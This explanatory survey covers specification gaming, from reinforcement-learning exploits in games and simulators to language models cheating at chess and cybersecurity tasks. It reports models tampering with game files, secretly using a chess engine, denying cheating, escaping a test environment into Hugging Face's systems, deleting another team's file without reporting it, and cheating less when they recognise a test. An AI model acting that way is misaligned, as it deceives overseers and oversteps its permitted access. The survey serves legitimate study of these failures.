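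OpenAI's *Reinforcement learning with prediction based rewards* proposed random network distillation to avoid the trap. The predictor is trained to match another network's output for the screen the agent has just reached, instead of forecasting the next screen. The other network's parameters are random but never change, so its output for a given screen is always the same. The predictor can therefore learn that output, and the reward fades. OpenAI called the method immune to the noisy-TV problem.

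That claim was too strong. *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) tested the method in a small grid world with one noisy room. Its agent spent roughly two to four times as long in that room as an agent using another method, even after it had found the goal. This is probably because a stream of random pictures keeps giving the predictor new inputs, even though each has a fixed answer. The noise did modest damage in this test, reducing the success rate by about 11 per cent, compared with 8 per cent for the other method.

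*Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) still calls robust exploration despite such distractions an open problem. It proposes rewarding the agent for improvements in the predictor's forecasts, since random channels never become easier to forecast. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) traces both the problem and this kind of solution to Jürgen Schmidhuber's 1991 work.

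### The same reward in different situations

Because the reward and the environment define a task together, the same reward can work well in one game and fail in another. Burda and colleagues trained agents on curiosity alone in 48 Atari games, and one version earned more points than random play in 75 per cent of them. In Super Mario Bros., a curious agent discovered 11 levels, because it had to keep moving forward to see anything new. Dharna and colleagues doubt that the CoastRunners boat would have learned to circle if the track had lacked a lagoon or its targets had been placed slightly differently.

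A later Pokémon experiment comes close to a controlled test of this. *Pokémon Red via Reinforcement Learning* (Pleines, Addis and colleagues, 2025), which Whidden co-wrote, gave agents 2 points for each story event or important battle and 0.005 for each new map coordinate. Agents also earned points for gaining levels and recovering health. Restoring one creature from no health to full earned 2.5 points, more than a story event, and agents could do it repeatedly.

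Agents that started with the creature Squirtle made little use of this. They healed about 13 times per game, and 85 per cent of them reached Cerulean City, the town beyond Mt. Moon. Agents that started with Bulbasaur healed 399 times on average, and none reached the city. Bulbasaur has a move that drains health from its opponent, and the wild Zubats in Mt. Moon can drain it back. The two could keep healing themselves in almost endless battles, and the agent earned a reward for each recovery. Both groups had the same reward function and map, and differed only in their starting creature.

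Without the healing reward, 26 per cent of the Bulbasaur agents reached the city. But most other agents did worse without it, because they stopped visiting the healing centres, which also serve as restart points after a defeat. The reward gave points for health gained but subtracted none for health lost, so the two did not cancel out, as they would under potential-based shaping. Performance was sensitive to other rewards too. Without the reward for new coordinates, the agents achieved no milestones, and with ten times the reward they explored almost constantly and only 4 per cent beat the first gym leader. In *PokeRL*, Mudireddy and Patibandla (2026) instead built safeguards against loops and repeated menu presses into the training environment.

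None of these exploits would stand out on a *learning curve*, the plot of reward against training time. When a boat learns to circle, its curve rises and ends above the human score. To discover the problem, researchers had to look at something the reward did not measure, such as which dungeon levels an agent visited or where it stood. Pleines and colleagues could diagnose the healing loop because they recorded story milestones and counted heals separately from the reward. Goodhart's law applies to such checks too, so they are most useful when they are kept out of training, unlike the test for reaching the Oracle, which was used in training.

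## Agents that exploit faults in the simulator

An agent can exploit the environment even when its reward is sound, because a simulator enforces only the rules that its designers wrote into it. Designers can forget to program rules that human players take for granted, such as that a ramp can't pass through a wall.

### Hide-and-seek

The best-known example comes from a hide-and-seek game that OpenAI built in MuJoCo, a physics simulator common in robotics research. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) describes an arena with one to three hiders, one to three seekers, movable boxes, two ramps and randomly placed walls. Agents can move, grab an object or lock it in place, and only the team that locked an object can unlock it.

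A game lasts 240 steps. For the first 96, the seekers can't move and nobody earns anything, so the hiders have time to prepare. After that, every hider earns +1 while the whole team is out of sight and −1 while a seeker can see any of them. The seekers earn the opposite. An agent that goes too far outside an 18-metre square gets a reward of −10.

The reward has no term for boxes or ramps. The agents learned by self-play, with one network controlling both teams, and each new strategy by one team gave the other an incentive to change its own.

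| Games played | Team | New strategy |
|---|---|---|
| From the start | Both | Seekers chase and hiders run away |
| About 25 million | Hiders | Build a shelter from boxes and lock it |
| About 100 million | Seekers | Push a ramp to the shelter and jump in |
| About 110 million | Hiders | Lock the ramps at the edge of the arena first |
| About 380 million | Seekers | Ride on top of a box to the shelter |
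| Later | Hiders | Lock every spare box before building |

The researchers had expected the contest to end with the locked ramps, which seemed to leave the seekers without any tools. Quanta Magazine reported that the researchers did not anticipate the next move, *box surfing*. A seeker drags a box to a locked ramp, climbs the ramp and steps onto the box. It then grabs the box it is standing on and rides it to the shelter.

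A person standing on a crate can't move it by walking, because walking requires pushing against the ground and they can push only against the crate. In the simulator, an agent moves by applying a force to itself, and it can do this without touching the ground. Grabbing the box ties it to the agent, so the force moves both.

Baker and colleagues left this fault in the game, and the hiders only partly countered it. Their reward kept falling even after they learned to lock the boxes, probably because teams of one or two often ran out of time. Teams of three locked 36 per cent more boxes than a lone hider.

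The researchers did have to fix another exploit. Dharna and colleagues say that the arena originally had no boundary, so hiders used their head start to grab a wall and run backwards indefinitely, keeping it between themselves and the seekers. The reward depends only on whether a seeker can see a hider, so a moving screen works as well as a shelter. Dharna and colleagues say the hiders always won this way, but Packt Hub, summarising OpenAI's findings, says that hiders learned to run away with a box only in rare cases. Both accounts can be true if hiders found the strategy in few training runs but won every game once they had. The researchers enclosed the arena and added the penalty for leaving it.

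Hiders also learned to get rid of ramps by pushing them into a corner at a certain angle, which sends them through the wall and out of the seekers' reach. MuJoCo calculates motion in small time steps and lets touching objects overlap slightly before a contact force separates them. The hider's push probably drives the ramp into the wall faster than that force can drive it out. In a simpler version of the game, Baker and colleagues penalised both teams for taking objects outside, which would discourage this trick. According to Packt Hub, seekers also learned to exploit ramps, by running at a wall with a ramp at an angle that launched them upwards.

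OpenAI presented the six stages as evidence that competition can teach agents complex strategies, including some the researchers did not know their environment allowed. Building shelters and using ramps support this well, since people could do the same with real boxes. But box surfing and the defence against it exist only because of a fault in the movement rules, and Baker and colleagues list surfing among the unwanted exploits. These two stages are therefore poor evidence for their further claim that the agents learn skills relevant to humans.

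The hiders also exploited the rules of the game, not just its physics. In one variant, they had to protect 50 pellets of food, and the researchers hoped they would build a large fort around it. The rules kept the seekers from moving during the preparation phase but let the hiders push them, so the hiders pushed them into a corner and trapped them there with boxes. A penalty for hiders who went near the walls, applied only after the preparation phase, did not prevent this. When the researchers extended the penalty to the whole game, the hiders stayed near the centre and used a long box to push the seekers away.

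### StarCraft agents and the enemy's shields

The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a test of cooperation between agents, led to one exploit of the reward and one of the simulator. *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019) sets up small battles in StarCraft II and gives every unit in one army its own learning agent, which sees only its surroundings. In that paper, the game's scripted AI controls the enemy units, so the agents trained against a fixed opponent, without self-play. Dharna and colleagues instead describe the enemy units as learning agents too.

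By default, the agents earn a shaped reward for damaging enemies, killing them and winning the battle. Units of one StarCraft race, the Protoss, have shields that grow back if left undamaged for a while. Samvelyan told Dharna and colleagues that the agents learned to attack these shields, let them recover and attack again, even when they could have killed the enemy.

Suppose an enemy has 100 points of health and 50 of shield, and each point of damage earns a reward of 1. Killing the enemy directly earns 150, but letting its shield recover fully $n$ times first earns $150 + 50n$. A bonus for winning does not remove this incentive, because the agents can collect the extra damage reward and still win before time runs out. Subtracting a point whenever a point of shield grows back would cancel the extra reward, as in potential-based shaping.

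The benchmark also offers an unshaped reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, which gives the agents no reason to wait for shields. Jakob Foerster, one of the benchmark's designers, told Dharna and colleagues about the first experiments without shaping. The reward rose, so training seemed to be going well, but when the researchers looked at the battles, they found that the agents had learned to leave the area in which the training program controlled them. The game's built-in AI then took command of their units and fought competently.

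The reward correctly recorded the team's wins, but the researchers wanted the learned policies to win the battles. The result of a battle doesn't show whether the policies or the built-in AI controlled the team. The researchers changed the boundary so that the built-in AI no longer took over.

Samvelyan and colleagues closed a similar loophole in the published benchmark. Idle units in StarCraft II normally return fire automatically, so an agent could fight without giving any orders. They gave the agents modified units that don't respond on their own, and left the enemy's units unchanged.

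### A bug in Q\*bert

*Back to Basics* (Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter, 2018) reports a bug in the Atari game Q\*bert, found while testing an evolution strategy, an alternative to the usual reinforcement learning algorithms. In each round, the program made 798 copies of a network, added random noise to each copy's parameters, and had every copy play the game. It then took a weighted average of the 50 highest-scoring copies and started the next round from that. Q\*bert has a single player, so there was no self-play.

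One trained network completed the first level and then jumped between platforms, seemingly at random. For reasons the researchers could not explain, the game did not advance to the second level. Instead, the platforms began to blink, and the agent's score climbed to nearly a million points before the time limit.

The trick failed in 22 of the network's 30 test games, which had slightly different starts, and those 22 ended with low scores. The other eight each scored nearly a million points and account for almost all of the average of 263,242. The next best training run with the same algorithm averaged 16,673.

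Krakovna and colleagues consider loopholes harmless in tests of which algorithm earns the most reward. In this case, however, comparing average scores would rank the network far above others that it usually doesn't beat.

Another solution relied on the rules of Q\*bert instead of a bug. When an enemy was next to it, the agent jumped off the edge and the enemy followed. The agent lost a life, but killing the enemy earned enough points for an extra life, so the agent repeated the cycle. This is closer to the endless circling in CoastRunners than to exploiting a bug.

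### Learned world models

The simulators described so far were programs that people wrote. A *world model* is a neural network that learns to imitate an environment, so that an agent can practise inside it instead of in the real game. The model's faults are harder to find because nobody wrote its rules down.

In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) built a learned simulator of a scenario from the video game Doom in which monsters throw fireballs across a room. The agent's score is the number of time steps it survives, up to 2,100. They recorded 10,000 games of random play and used them to train two networks. One learned to compress each picture into a short list of numbers, and the other learned to predict the next list and whether the agent would die. They then trained a controller with only 1,088 parameters entirely inside this simulator, without a learning opponent.

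In early experiments, the controller found ways of moving that stopped the monsters from firing in some games and made fireballs disappear as they formed in others. Neither is possible in Doom. Ha and Schmidhuber gave two reasons. The world model had learned from random play, so its predictions were unreliable in situations that random play rarely reaches. The controller also received the model's internal memory as an input, which is like letting a player see the inner workings of the game engine.

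The researchers addressed this by making the world model less predictable. A setting called *temperature* controls how much randomness goes into each prediction. They trained a controller at each of five temperatures, then tested each controller in the real game.

| Temperature | Average score in the world model | Average score in Doom |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
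| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

The two controllers with nearly perfect scores in the world model had learned nothing useful, since they did no better in the real Doom game than a random policy, which averaged 210. At a temperature of 0.10, the agent didn't need an exploit, because the monsters in the world model never fired, whatever it did. Raising the temperature added randomness, which made exploits less reliable, but too much made the game too hard to learn from. Finding the best temperature required tests in the real game, which a world model is meant to replace.

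Later work suggests that this weakness is general. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* shows how to keep the damage small when only near-term rewards count. It also proves that a world model is exploitable over the set of all policies that may depend on the time step as well as the state, unless the model ranks every policy exactly as reality does, or either the model or reality gives every policy the same return. Restricting the agent to a finite list of policies does not reliably prevent exploitation. The conditions that guarantee a safe proxy reward for such a list don't guarantee a safe world model.

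*RENEW* (2026) calls model exploitation the central vulnerability of training inside learned models. *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL* (2026) describes a case in which a humanoid robot was trained to pick up a box. Inside the world model, the policy learned to move the hand into a lifting pose, which made the box jump into its grasp. In another attempt, the hand stayed at a distance and the box slid towards it. The researchers ran these policies on the real robot, where the tricks don't work, and used the recordings to correct the model. Ha and Schmidhuber had suggested a similar cycle for harder tasks, in which the agent's own play supplies new training data for the world model.

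A world model, which is a learned imitation of a game, can also produce rewards that the real game would not give. In *Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience* (2026), a language model playing a text adventure inside a world model tried to dance in a closet. The world model returned a message that dancing was impossible there, but still awarded ten points. The language model inferred that amusing actions earn points and tried singing next.

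### A level designer that took sides

Researchers can also train a network to design the levels on which another agent practises. If the designer earns reward whenever the agent fails, it tends to produce impossible levels, which teach the agent nothing. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, proposed a method called PAIRED to avoid this. It adds a second player, the *antagonist*, alongside the *protagonist* that the researchers want to train. On a level $\theta$, the designer's reward is

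$$U^{\theta}(\text{antagonist}) - U^{\theta}(\text{protagonist})$$

where $U^{\theta}$ is a player's return on that level. An impossible level earns the designer nothing, because both players fail. The designer does best with a level that the antagonist can solve and the protagonist can't yet solve. The antagonist earns the same reward as the designer, and the protagonist earns its negative.

Protagonists trained with PAIRED solved an unfamiliar labyrinth in 40 per cent of attempts. Agents trained against a designer rewarded only for making them fail solved it in 10 per cent, and agents trained on random mazes never solved it.

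But Dharna and colleagues report that the method went wrong on simulated robots. The designer could interfere with the robot's joints during an attempt. It appeared to tell the two players apart, making the task easier for the antagonist and applying much stronger forces to the protagonist. This widened the gap between their scores without teaching the protagonist anything useful.

The formula assumes that both players face the same level. This was always true in the mazes, because the designer placed every wall before either player started. A designer that acts during an attempt can respond to what each player does, and so can treat the two differently. Suppose both players would score 500 under the same forces, which would earn the designer nothing. If the designer helps one player reach 900 and holds the other to 100, it earns 800.

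Dharna and colleagues never fully worked out how the designer told the players apart. They suggest that the two may have moved differently enough for the robot's position to reveal which one was in control. The antagonist could also have learned to return to positions that the designer recognised. Fixing the whole sequence of forces before either player began would rule this out.

This account is hard to reconcile with the published results. Dennis and colleagues report a successful test on a one-legged hopping robot, in which the designer also applied forces at every step. PAIRED's policies coped better with changes in mass and friction than policies trained against a purely hostile designer. The collusion may have occurred in other runs or in a different version of the experiment. PAIRED's policies could also have done better despite some collusion, because the hostile designer eventually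 made the task impossible and drove the agent's reward to zero.

### Does competition expose faults or create them?

Of the systems above, only hide-and-seek used self-play. PAIRED trained three separate learners with partly opposed rewards, which is competition but not self-play. The StarCraft agents fought a script, and the agents in Q\*bert and Doom had no learning opponent either, so an agent can find a fault without one.

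Competition can give agents a reason to exploit a fault they previously had little use for. The movement rules in hide-and-seek allowed box surfing from the first game, but while the ramps were free, seekers could reach a shelter more easily by pushing a ramp to it. Surfing became valuable only after the hiders locked the ramps away. Both teams then adapted to the fault, and the hiders used their preparation time to guard against something that real boxes can't do.

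An opponent can also limit an exploit if the game allows a counter. Hiders could lock boxes to stop seekers from surfing on them, but seekers had no similar way to stop a hider from running across an endless plain, so people had to change the arena. Even a perfect counter would leave the fault in the simulator. Theories of when self-play converges take the rules of the game as given, and for a learning agent those rules are whatever the program allows, so an agent that had mastered hide-and-seek in this simulator would still surf whenever surfing helped it win.

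Varying the environment didn't prevent these exploits either. Baker and colleagues found that agents reached all six stages, including box surfing, when walls and starting positions changed from game to game, but only the first two when everything was fixed and there were no walls. Varied layouts force agents to learn strategies that work across many layouts, and box surfing is one of these because the movement rules are always the same.

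The evidence shows how competition led to particular exploits, but not whether it produces more of them overall. To test that directly, researchers could train agents with and without learning opponents in the same simulator and count the faults each group exploited. Baker and colleagues came close when they trained agents to seek novelty in the hide-and-seek arena, but they measured how far the agents and boxes moved, not how many bugs the agents found.

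Exploits are also harder to detect from the reward in a competitive game, because one side's gain is the other's loss. A steady reward can mean that both teams are improving or that neither is. Baker and colleagues tracked how often agents moved and locked objects, but box surfing raised box movement only slightly.

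## Language models that cheat at chess

The agents described so far received only observations and rewards, but a large language model can read its instructions. It has also learned from a vast amount of human writing, including writing about the rules of chess and about cheating. If it wins a game by improper means, that is harder to attribute to a lack of information. Chess-playing language models are a hard test for the definition of specification gaming because they can often infer rules that nobody wrote down.

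The CoastRunners boat learned to circle because circling earned reward during training. The language models below were given the chess task only after they had been trained, mostly on text and on tasks such as programming. They received no reward during the game and their parameters did not change, so researchers who reserve "reward hacking" for exploits that arise in training would not use the term here. The specification in these cases is a written request and the program that records who won.

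### Tampering with the game

Palisade Research, a nonprofit that looks for dangerous behaviour in AI systems, ran the best-known experiment and published it as *Demonstrating Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Bondarenko, Volk and colleagues, 2025). The researchers told each model to win against Stockfish and let it run commands on the computer that hosted the game. The models could not beat Stockfish by playing chess, but they could interfere with the files and programs that ran the game.

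Ward (2026), in *You cannot allow an AI to break the law*, gives the figures from the paper's third version, which replaced those in early press coverage. OpenAI's o3 tampered with the game in 88 per cent of its runs and never won by normal play. The older o1-preview tried to tamper in 36 per cent of 123 runs.

Both are *reasoning models*, trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. Bondarenko and colleagues found that two models without this training, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, tampered only after being told in the prompt that normal play would not work. That hint makes their behaviour harder to judge, because asking a model to win while telling it that normal play won't work comes close to asking for another method.

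Critics of the experiment objected that editing a game file is often acceptable, as when a programmer sets up a position to test a chess program. Its defenders replied that chess has well-known rules, which the models have learned. In the defenders' view, altering the board doesn't satisfy the literal instruction, because a win at chess requires legal moves. It only causes the program that records the result to record a win. Krakovna and colleagues count such programs as part of the specification, so the tampering still fits their definition of specification gaming.

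### Asking the opponent's engine for moves

In 2026 Dean Valentine of Goodhart Labs built a chess test with a shortcut that breaks no rule of chess. echohive's *Astra Chess Reward Hacking*, a web article from September that also reports its own small experiment, describes the set-up. The model plays White against Stockfish. The prompt says that the test measures the model's ability to play chess and that only a win scores. If the model looks around the computer, it can find a service that runs the chess engine and recommends moves. The prompt doesn't forbid using the service. Researchers call a test with a tempting shortcut a *honeypot*.

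OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra used the engine in all of its first ten games, and in eight of ten on an updated version of the test. Valentine also tested Anthropic's Claude Fable, and according to the title of the resulting post, both models "still hack".

Astra's moves were legal and its wins were real, but Stockfish had found the moves, so the wins weren't evidence of Astra's own ability. The StarCraft agents that let the game's built-in AI take over their units had done much the same. Astra has also done something similar outside a honeypot. Kotzer (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Gets Frustrated Losing At StarCraft And Decides To Cheat*, reports that Astra swapped in a human-made bot during a tournament between StarCraft bots written by AI models and bots written by people.

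In November, Hoang repeated the Astra half of Valentine's test (*Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, 2026). Astra used the engine in all 20 games, winning 19 and drawing one, and never mentioned it in its final output. Hoang noticed that the phrase "your ability" is ambiguous. OpenAI trained Astra to use tools, so its ability could reasonably include whatever tools it finds. When a linked file defined the phrase as the model's own knowledge, understanding and reasoning, Astra lost all five games without using the engine.

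Hoang then looked for a shorter clarification that still did not prohibit the engine. After trying 41 versions three times each, Hoang ran the five most promising for ten new games.

| Wording | Games in which Astra used the engine |
|---|---|
| "your ability" (original) | 20 of 20 |
| "your own reasoning" in its place | 1 of 10 |
| Linked definition: "Own reasoning." | 0 of 10 |
| Linked definition: "Your own reasoning." | 0 of 10 |
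| Linked definition: "Your own ability means reasoning." | 0 of 10 |
| Linked definition: "Your own knowledge." | 3 of 10 |

The drop is too large to be chance, although ten games are too few to measure the new rate precisely. The 95 per cent confidence interval for 20 games out of 20 extends down to about 83 per cent, while the interval for one game out of ten extends up to about 45 per cent. The chosen wordings were also tested in new games, so a lucky streak in the first three trials cannot explain the low numbers.

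Factors other than the prompt's wording also matter. echohive ran Valentine's original prompt with a lower reasoning setting and different software for running the model, and Astra used the engine in only three games out of ten. Ten more agents first received a 95-word appeal to honesty and integrity that did not mention engines. None of them used the engine, and all ten lost. The difference between these two groups could easily be luck. If the appeal had no effect and three of the 20 agents were going to cheat anyway, all three would be in the group without the appeal about one time in ten.

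### Did Astra misread the task or disregard it?

Hoang argues that failing to infer an unstated rule is different from knowingly breaking one, and that the replication weakens the case that Astra did the latter. The games with clearer prompts support this reading. In those games, Astra could still use the engine and scored only by winning, but it usually played on without the engine and lost. A model trying to win by any available means would have used the engine.

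However, a model that had understood the unstated rule and ignored it could produce the same results. Similarly, an employee may know that the office printer is not for personal printing, use it that way anyway, and stop when a notice goes up. The change in behaviour would not show that the employee had misunderstood before. Hoang's experiment shows that a clear statement of the rule changes what Astra does, but it does not show what Astra had inferred from the original prompt.

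Evidence from other tasks suggests that models disregard what users want rather than misunderstand it. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by the AI evaluator METR, describes models that exploited bugs in scoring code. The models showed awareness that users would not want this, and disavowed cheating when asked. The UK's AI Security Institute later tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. Most would not admit to cheating when asked, according to Constantin's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (2026).

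Astra's silence about the engine in 20 games is only weak evidence for the same conclusion, because a model that believed the engine was allowed would have had no special reason to mention it. Concealment seems unlikely in one game from echohive's test, in which the agent announced that it would use Stockfish to check its moves, then ran 63 engine searches and won.

A more direct test would be to show Astra the original prompt in a separate conversation and ask whether engine moves count as its own ability. If its answers were consistently no, but it still used the engine in games, it would be much harder to argue that it had misread the prompt. Even this would leave some doubt, because the question draws attention to an issue the model might not consider while playing.

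There may also be no single answer to what the model understood. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, published in April 2026, attributes much of such behaviour to a jumble of motivations that did well in training. On this account, models are drawn towards whatever looks like success at the task and then rationalise it, without deliberately planning to break a rule.

Astra's behaviour is specification gaming on either reading, because Valentine wanted to measure how well Astra itself plays chess, and the definition doesn't depend on what the agent knows. But the two readings suggest different remedies. If Astra misread the prompt, the prompt is largely at fault, and a clearer one should fix the problem. If Astra disregarded a rule it understood, a clearer prompt helps only to the extent that the model treats written rules as more binding than unwritten ones.

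### The limits of better instructions

Explicit bans reduce cheating but do not eliminate it. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks with three different prompts, and had all 1,518 runs audited individually. Without a ban, models cheated in 33.0 per cent of runs, for example by searching the internet for published solutions. The strictest prompt, which listed prohibited behaviours and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, reduced the rate to 8.5 per cent, but eight models still passed some tasks by cheating. Ambiguous instructions are a poor explanation for the cheating that remained under this prompt.

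The bans increased cheating in four models. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), by MIRI, a research institute that warns about the risks of advanced AI, includes a similar case. A model hacked a task 80 per cent of the time with the original prompt, and 95 per cent when the prompt asked it to use only methods the designer probably intended.

In a reply to Hoang, Brendan Long objected that even an instruction that works may be hard to find in advance. An experimenter can try dozens of wordings and keep the one that produces the intended behaviour, but someone with a real task has to choose a wording before knowing what the model will do. A user who wanted to rule out the engine might just as naturally have written "your own knowledge", and Astra still used the engine in three of ten games with that wording.

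A mistake can also affect people uninvolved in the task. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that in July 2026 a group of OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face to look for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation. A tester who had considered only cheating inside the environment might well have written no instruction against this.

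This limits how reassuring experiments with bans are, since the experimenters usually know which shortcut they are banning. To address this problem, *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants detectable shortcuts in programming and command-line tasks and varies how much the prompt reveals about them, so researchers can check whether a general warning also prevents exploits that its author did not foresee.

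### How training on other tasks contributes

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of openly available models to look for what makes language models cheat at chess if nobody trained them to. The second model in each pair had additional training, including reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, mostly in mathematics and programming.

They tested the models in eight settings. In one, a model must summarise several articles, but one file is empty. It games the task if it invents a summary that passes a loose automatic check, without saying that the article was missing. In another, a programming problem includes a test with a wrong expected answer, so a program must produce a wrong result to pass every test. In a third, a sales assistant can reach its quota only by recording an invalid sale.

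The further-trained model gamed its tasks more often in all four pairs, with relative increases of between 32 and 170 per cent. A 170 per cent increase would raise a rate of 10 per cent to 27 per cent. The average increase was 301 per cent in the programming settings and 43 per cent in the others. This fits the idea that habits from training carry over most strongly to similar tasks, and may help explain why reasoning models tampered so readily in Palisade's experiment, where the model acted by running computer commands.

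Part of the increase may reflect greater ability, since some of the less-trained models struggled in the complicated settings and never got far enough to cheat. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also could not tell whether training had rewarded actual exploits, which the models then repeated elsewhere, or had taught a general style of reasoning that makes exploits easier to find. Letting a model reason for longer had a weaker effect. All six models tested gamed more often at high reasoning effort than at low, but for three of them the difference was within the margin of error.

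The study also acknowledges that some of its instructions may be ambiguous. In most settings, though, at least one model rarely gamed the task, so the instructions were probably clear enough to follow. Telling models not to use the specific exploit reduced gaming in every model except one that rarely gamed anyway. The rate fell almost to zero in the sales setting, but much less in the programming ones.

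### Do the newest models cheat less?

In early December 2026, news reports said that the latest models from OpenAI and Anthropic cheat far less than others. Their figures come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by the AI security company Gray Swan. Its reward-hacking score is the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios built around ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report it.

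GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest score of the 20 models, at 0.8 per cent. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both scored 4.1 per cent, while Grok 4.7, from xAI's successor SpaceXAI, scored 50.9 per cent and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 62.8 per cent. Faisal says each variant of a scenario ran five times. If there was about one variant per scenario, a score of 0.8 per cent amounts to a single run.

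These results are compatible with the chess tests, because they concern a later version of Astra and different tasks, and a model's cheating rate varies widely between tests. On a benchmark that Goodhart Labs is still developing, Opus 5.5 cheated about 30 per cent of the time and Fable 5.2 about 10 per cent. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* found much lower rates among 13 somewhat older models, from zero for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9 per cent for a DeepSeek-R1 model. The tracker is good evidence that models behave differently in the same scenarios, but a score of 0.8 per cent doesn't mean that a model will cheat on 0.8 per cent of the tasks people give it.

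A low score could also mean that a model behaves better when it recognises a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a honeypot that Fable 5.2 often failed and added one line saying that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 per cent, while that of the previous version, Fable 5.1, hardly changed, going from 57 to 53 per cent. peralice calls these results very tentative. Fable 5.2 also exploited flaws in a programming task that nobody had designed as a honeypot.

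Tests of single agents also do not show what happens when agents share their work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents. When the instructions said that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 per cent of agents cheated in the first round, before they could see anyone else's work. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94 per cent cheated too. Rejecting a cheat did not reliably stop it from spreading, since 34 per cent of agents still cheated after seeing an AI reviewer reject one.

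## Does self-play make an agent hard to beat?

Many of the failures described so far came from a reward that measured the wrong thing. A Go program that trains against itself looks much safer, because its reward is the result of the game and its opponent improves as fast as it does. The argument that such a program should be robust has three premises:

1. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, winning is exactly what the designers want.
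2. Self-play brings a policy ever closer to an equilibrium.
3. No opponent can exploit an equilibrium policy.

If all three hold, a strong self-play agent should have no weakness that an opponent can easily find. Wang and colleagues present this as a reasonable hope, although their attacks on KataGo contradict it.

### Equilibrium and exploitability

In a *two-player zero-sum game*, the two players' results always add up to zero. Let $u(\pi_1, \pi_2)$ be the first player's expected result when the players use policies $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$. The two policies form a *Nash equilibrium* if neither player can do better by changing policy alone. Every finite game of this kind has a single *value*,

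$$v^* = \max_{\pi_1}\min_{\pi_2} u(\pi_1,\pi_2) = \min_{\pi_2}\max_{\pi_1} u(\pi_1,\pi_2)$$

A first player who uses an equilibrium policy gets at least $v^*$ on average against any opponent, and a second player who uses one holds any opponent to at most $v^*$ on average. If the players take turns going first, neither has an advantage and the value is 0.

A *best response* to a policy is whatever policy earns the most against it. The exploitability of $\pi$ is the amount by which a best response beats the value of the game:

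$$\text{exploitability}(\pi) = \max_{\pi'} u(\pi', \pi) - v^*$$

In rock-paper-scissors, with 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, the equilibrium is to play each move a third of the time. Suppose a player chooses rock with probability 0.4 and the other two moves with probability 0.3 each. An opponent who always plays paper wins 0.4 of the games and loses 0.3, for an average gain of 0.1 per game. Constant rock gains nothing and constant scissors loses 0.1, so the player's exploitability is 0.1. The equal mixture has an exploitability of 0, but it gains nothing from an opponent who always plays rock, so an equilibrium policy can be safe without being good at exploiting an opponent's mistakes.

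Low exploitability is a demanding standard because it is measured against the opponent best able to beat the agent. A Go program might blunder in only one position in a million, yet an opponent who knew about these positions could always steer the game into one. The program would have an almost perfect record against ordinary players but lose every game to its best response.

### Learning from the latest opponent, or from all of them

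The simplest form of self-play trains each new version of an agent to beat the last one. In rock-paper-scissors, an agent that starts with rock switches to paper, then to scissors, then back to rock. Each version always beats the one before it, but the thousandth is as easy to exploit as the first. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) uses this example to explain *forgetting*, in which an agent keeps improving against its current opponent but loses the ability to beat older ones.

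*Fictitious play*, which George Brown proposed around 1950, avoids this by having each player respond to the average of all the opponent's past moves. If two such players both start with rock, and switch moves whenever another is equally good, they next play paper twice and scissors three times. Their average policy over those six rounds is one-sixth rock, one-third paper and one-half scissors, which a best response beats by 1/6 per game on average. After 15 rounds, they have played rock four times, paper five and scissors six, and a best response wins by 1/15 per game.

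Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that this works in every finite two-player zero-sum game, as *Do Not Discretize, Optimize* (2026) recounts. Her proof concerns the average policy, though, and in the example each player's latest policy is still a single move, which an opponent could beat every time.

The proof also allows convergence to be extremely slow. In 1959 Samuel Karlin conjectured that exploitability falls at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{t}$ after $t$ rounds, so that cutting it to a tenth takes about 100 times as many rounds. Wang (2025), in *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play*, found a game with ten moves per player where it falls only as $1/t^{1/3}$, so the same cut takes about 1,000 times as many. *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play* (2026) shows that in other games the exponent can be arbitrarily close to zero. These games were specially constructed,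 and Karlin's rate does hold for a generalised form of rock-paper-scissors. Still, general guarantees are of little practical use in a game like Go, because the number of strategies is so large. Even noughts and crosses has more than $10^{567}$, if a strategy is a complete plan for every position.

Practical systems depart from fictitious play in several ways:

- **Opponents:** AlphaZero trained only against its current network. OpenAI Five played 80 per cent of its games against its latest version and 20 per cent against older ones.
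- **The policy that plays:** Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, say that OpenAI Five used the latest policy instead of an average. AlphaZero did the same.
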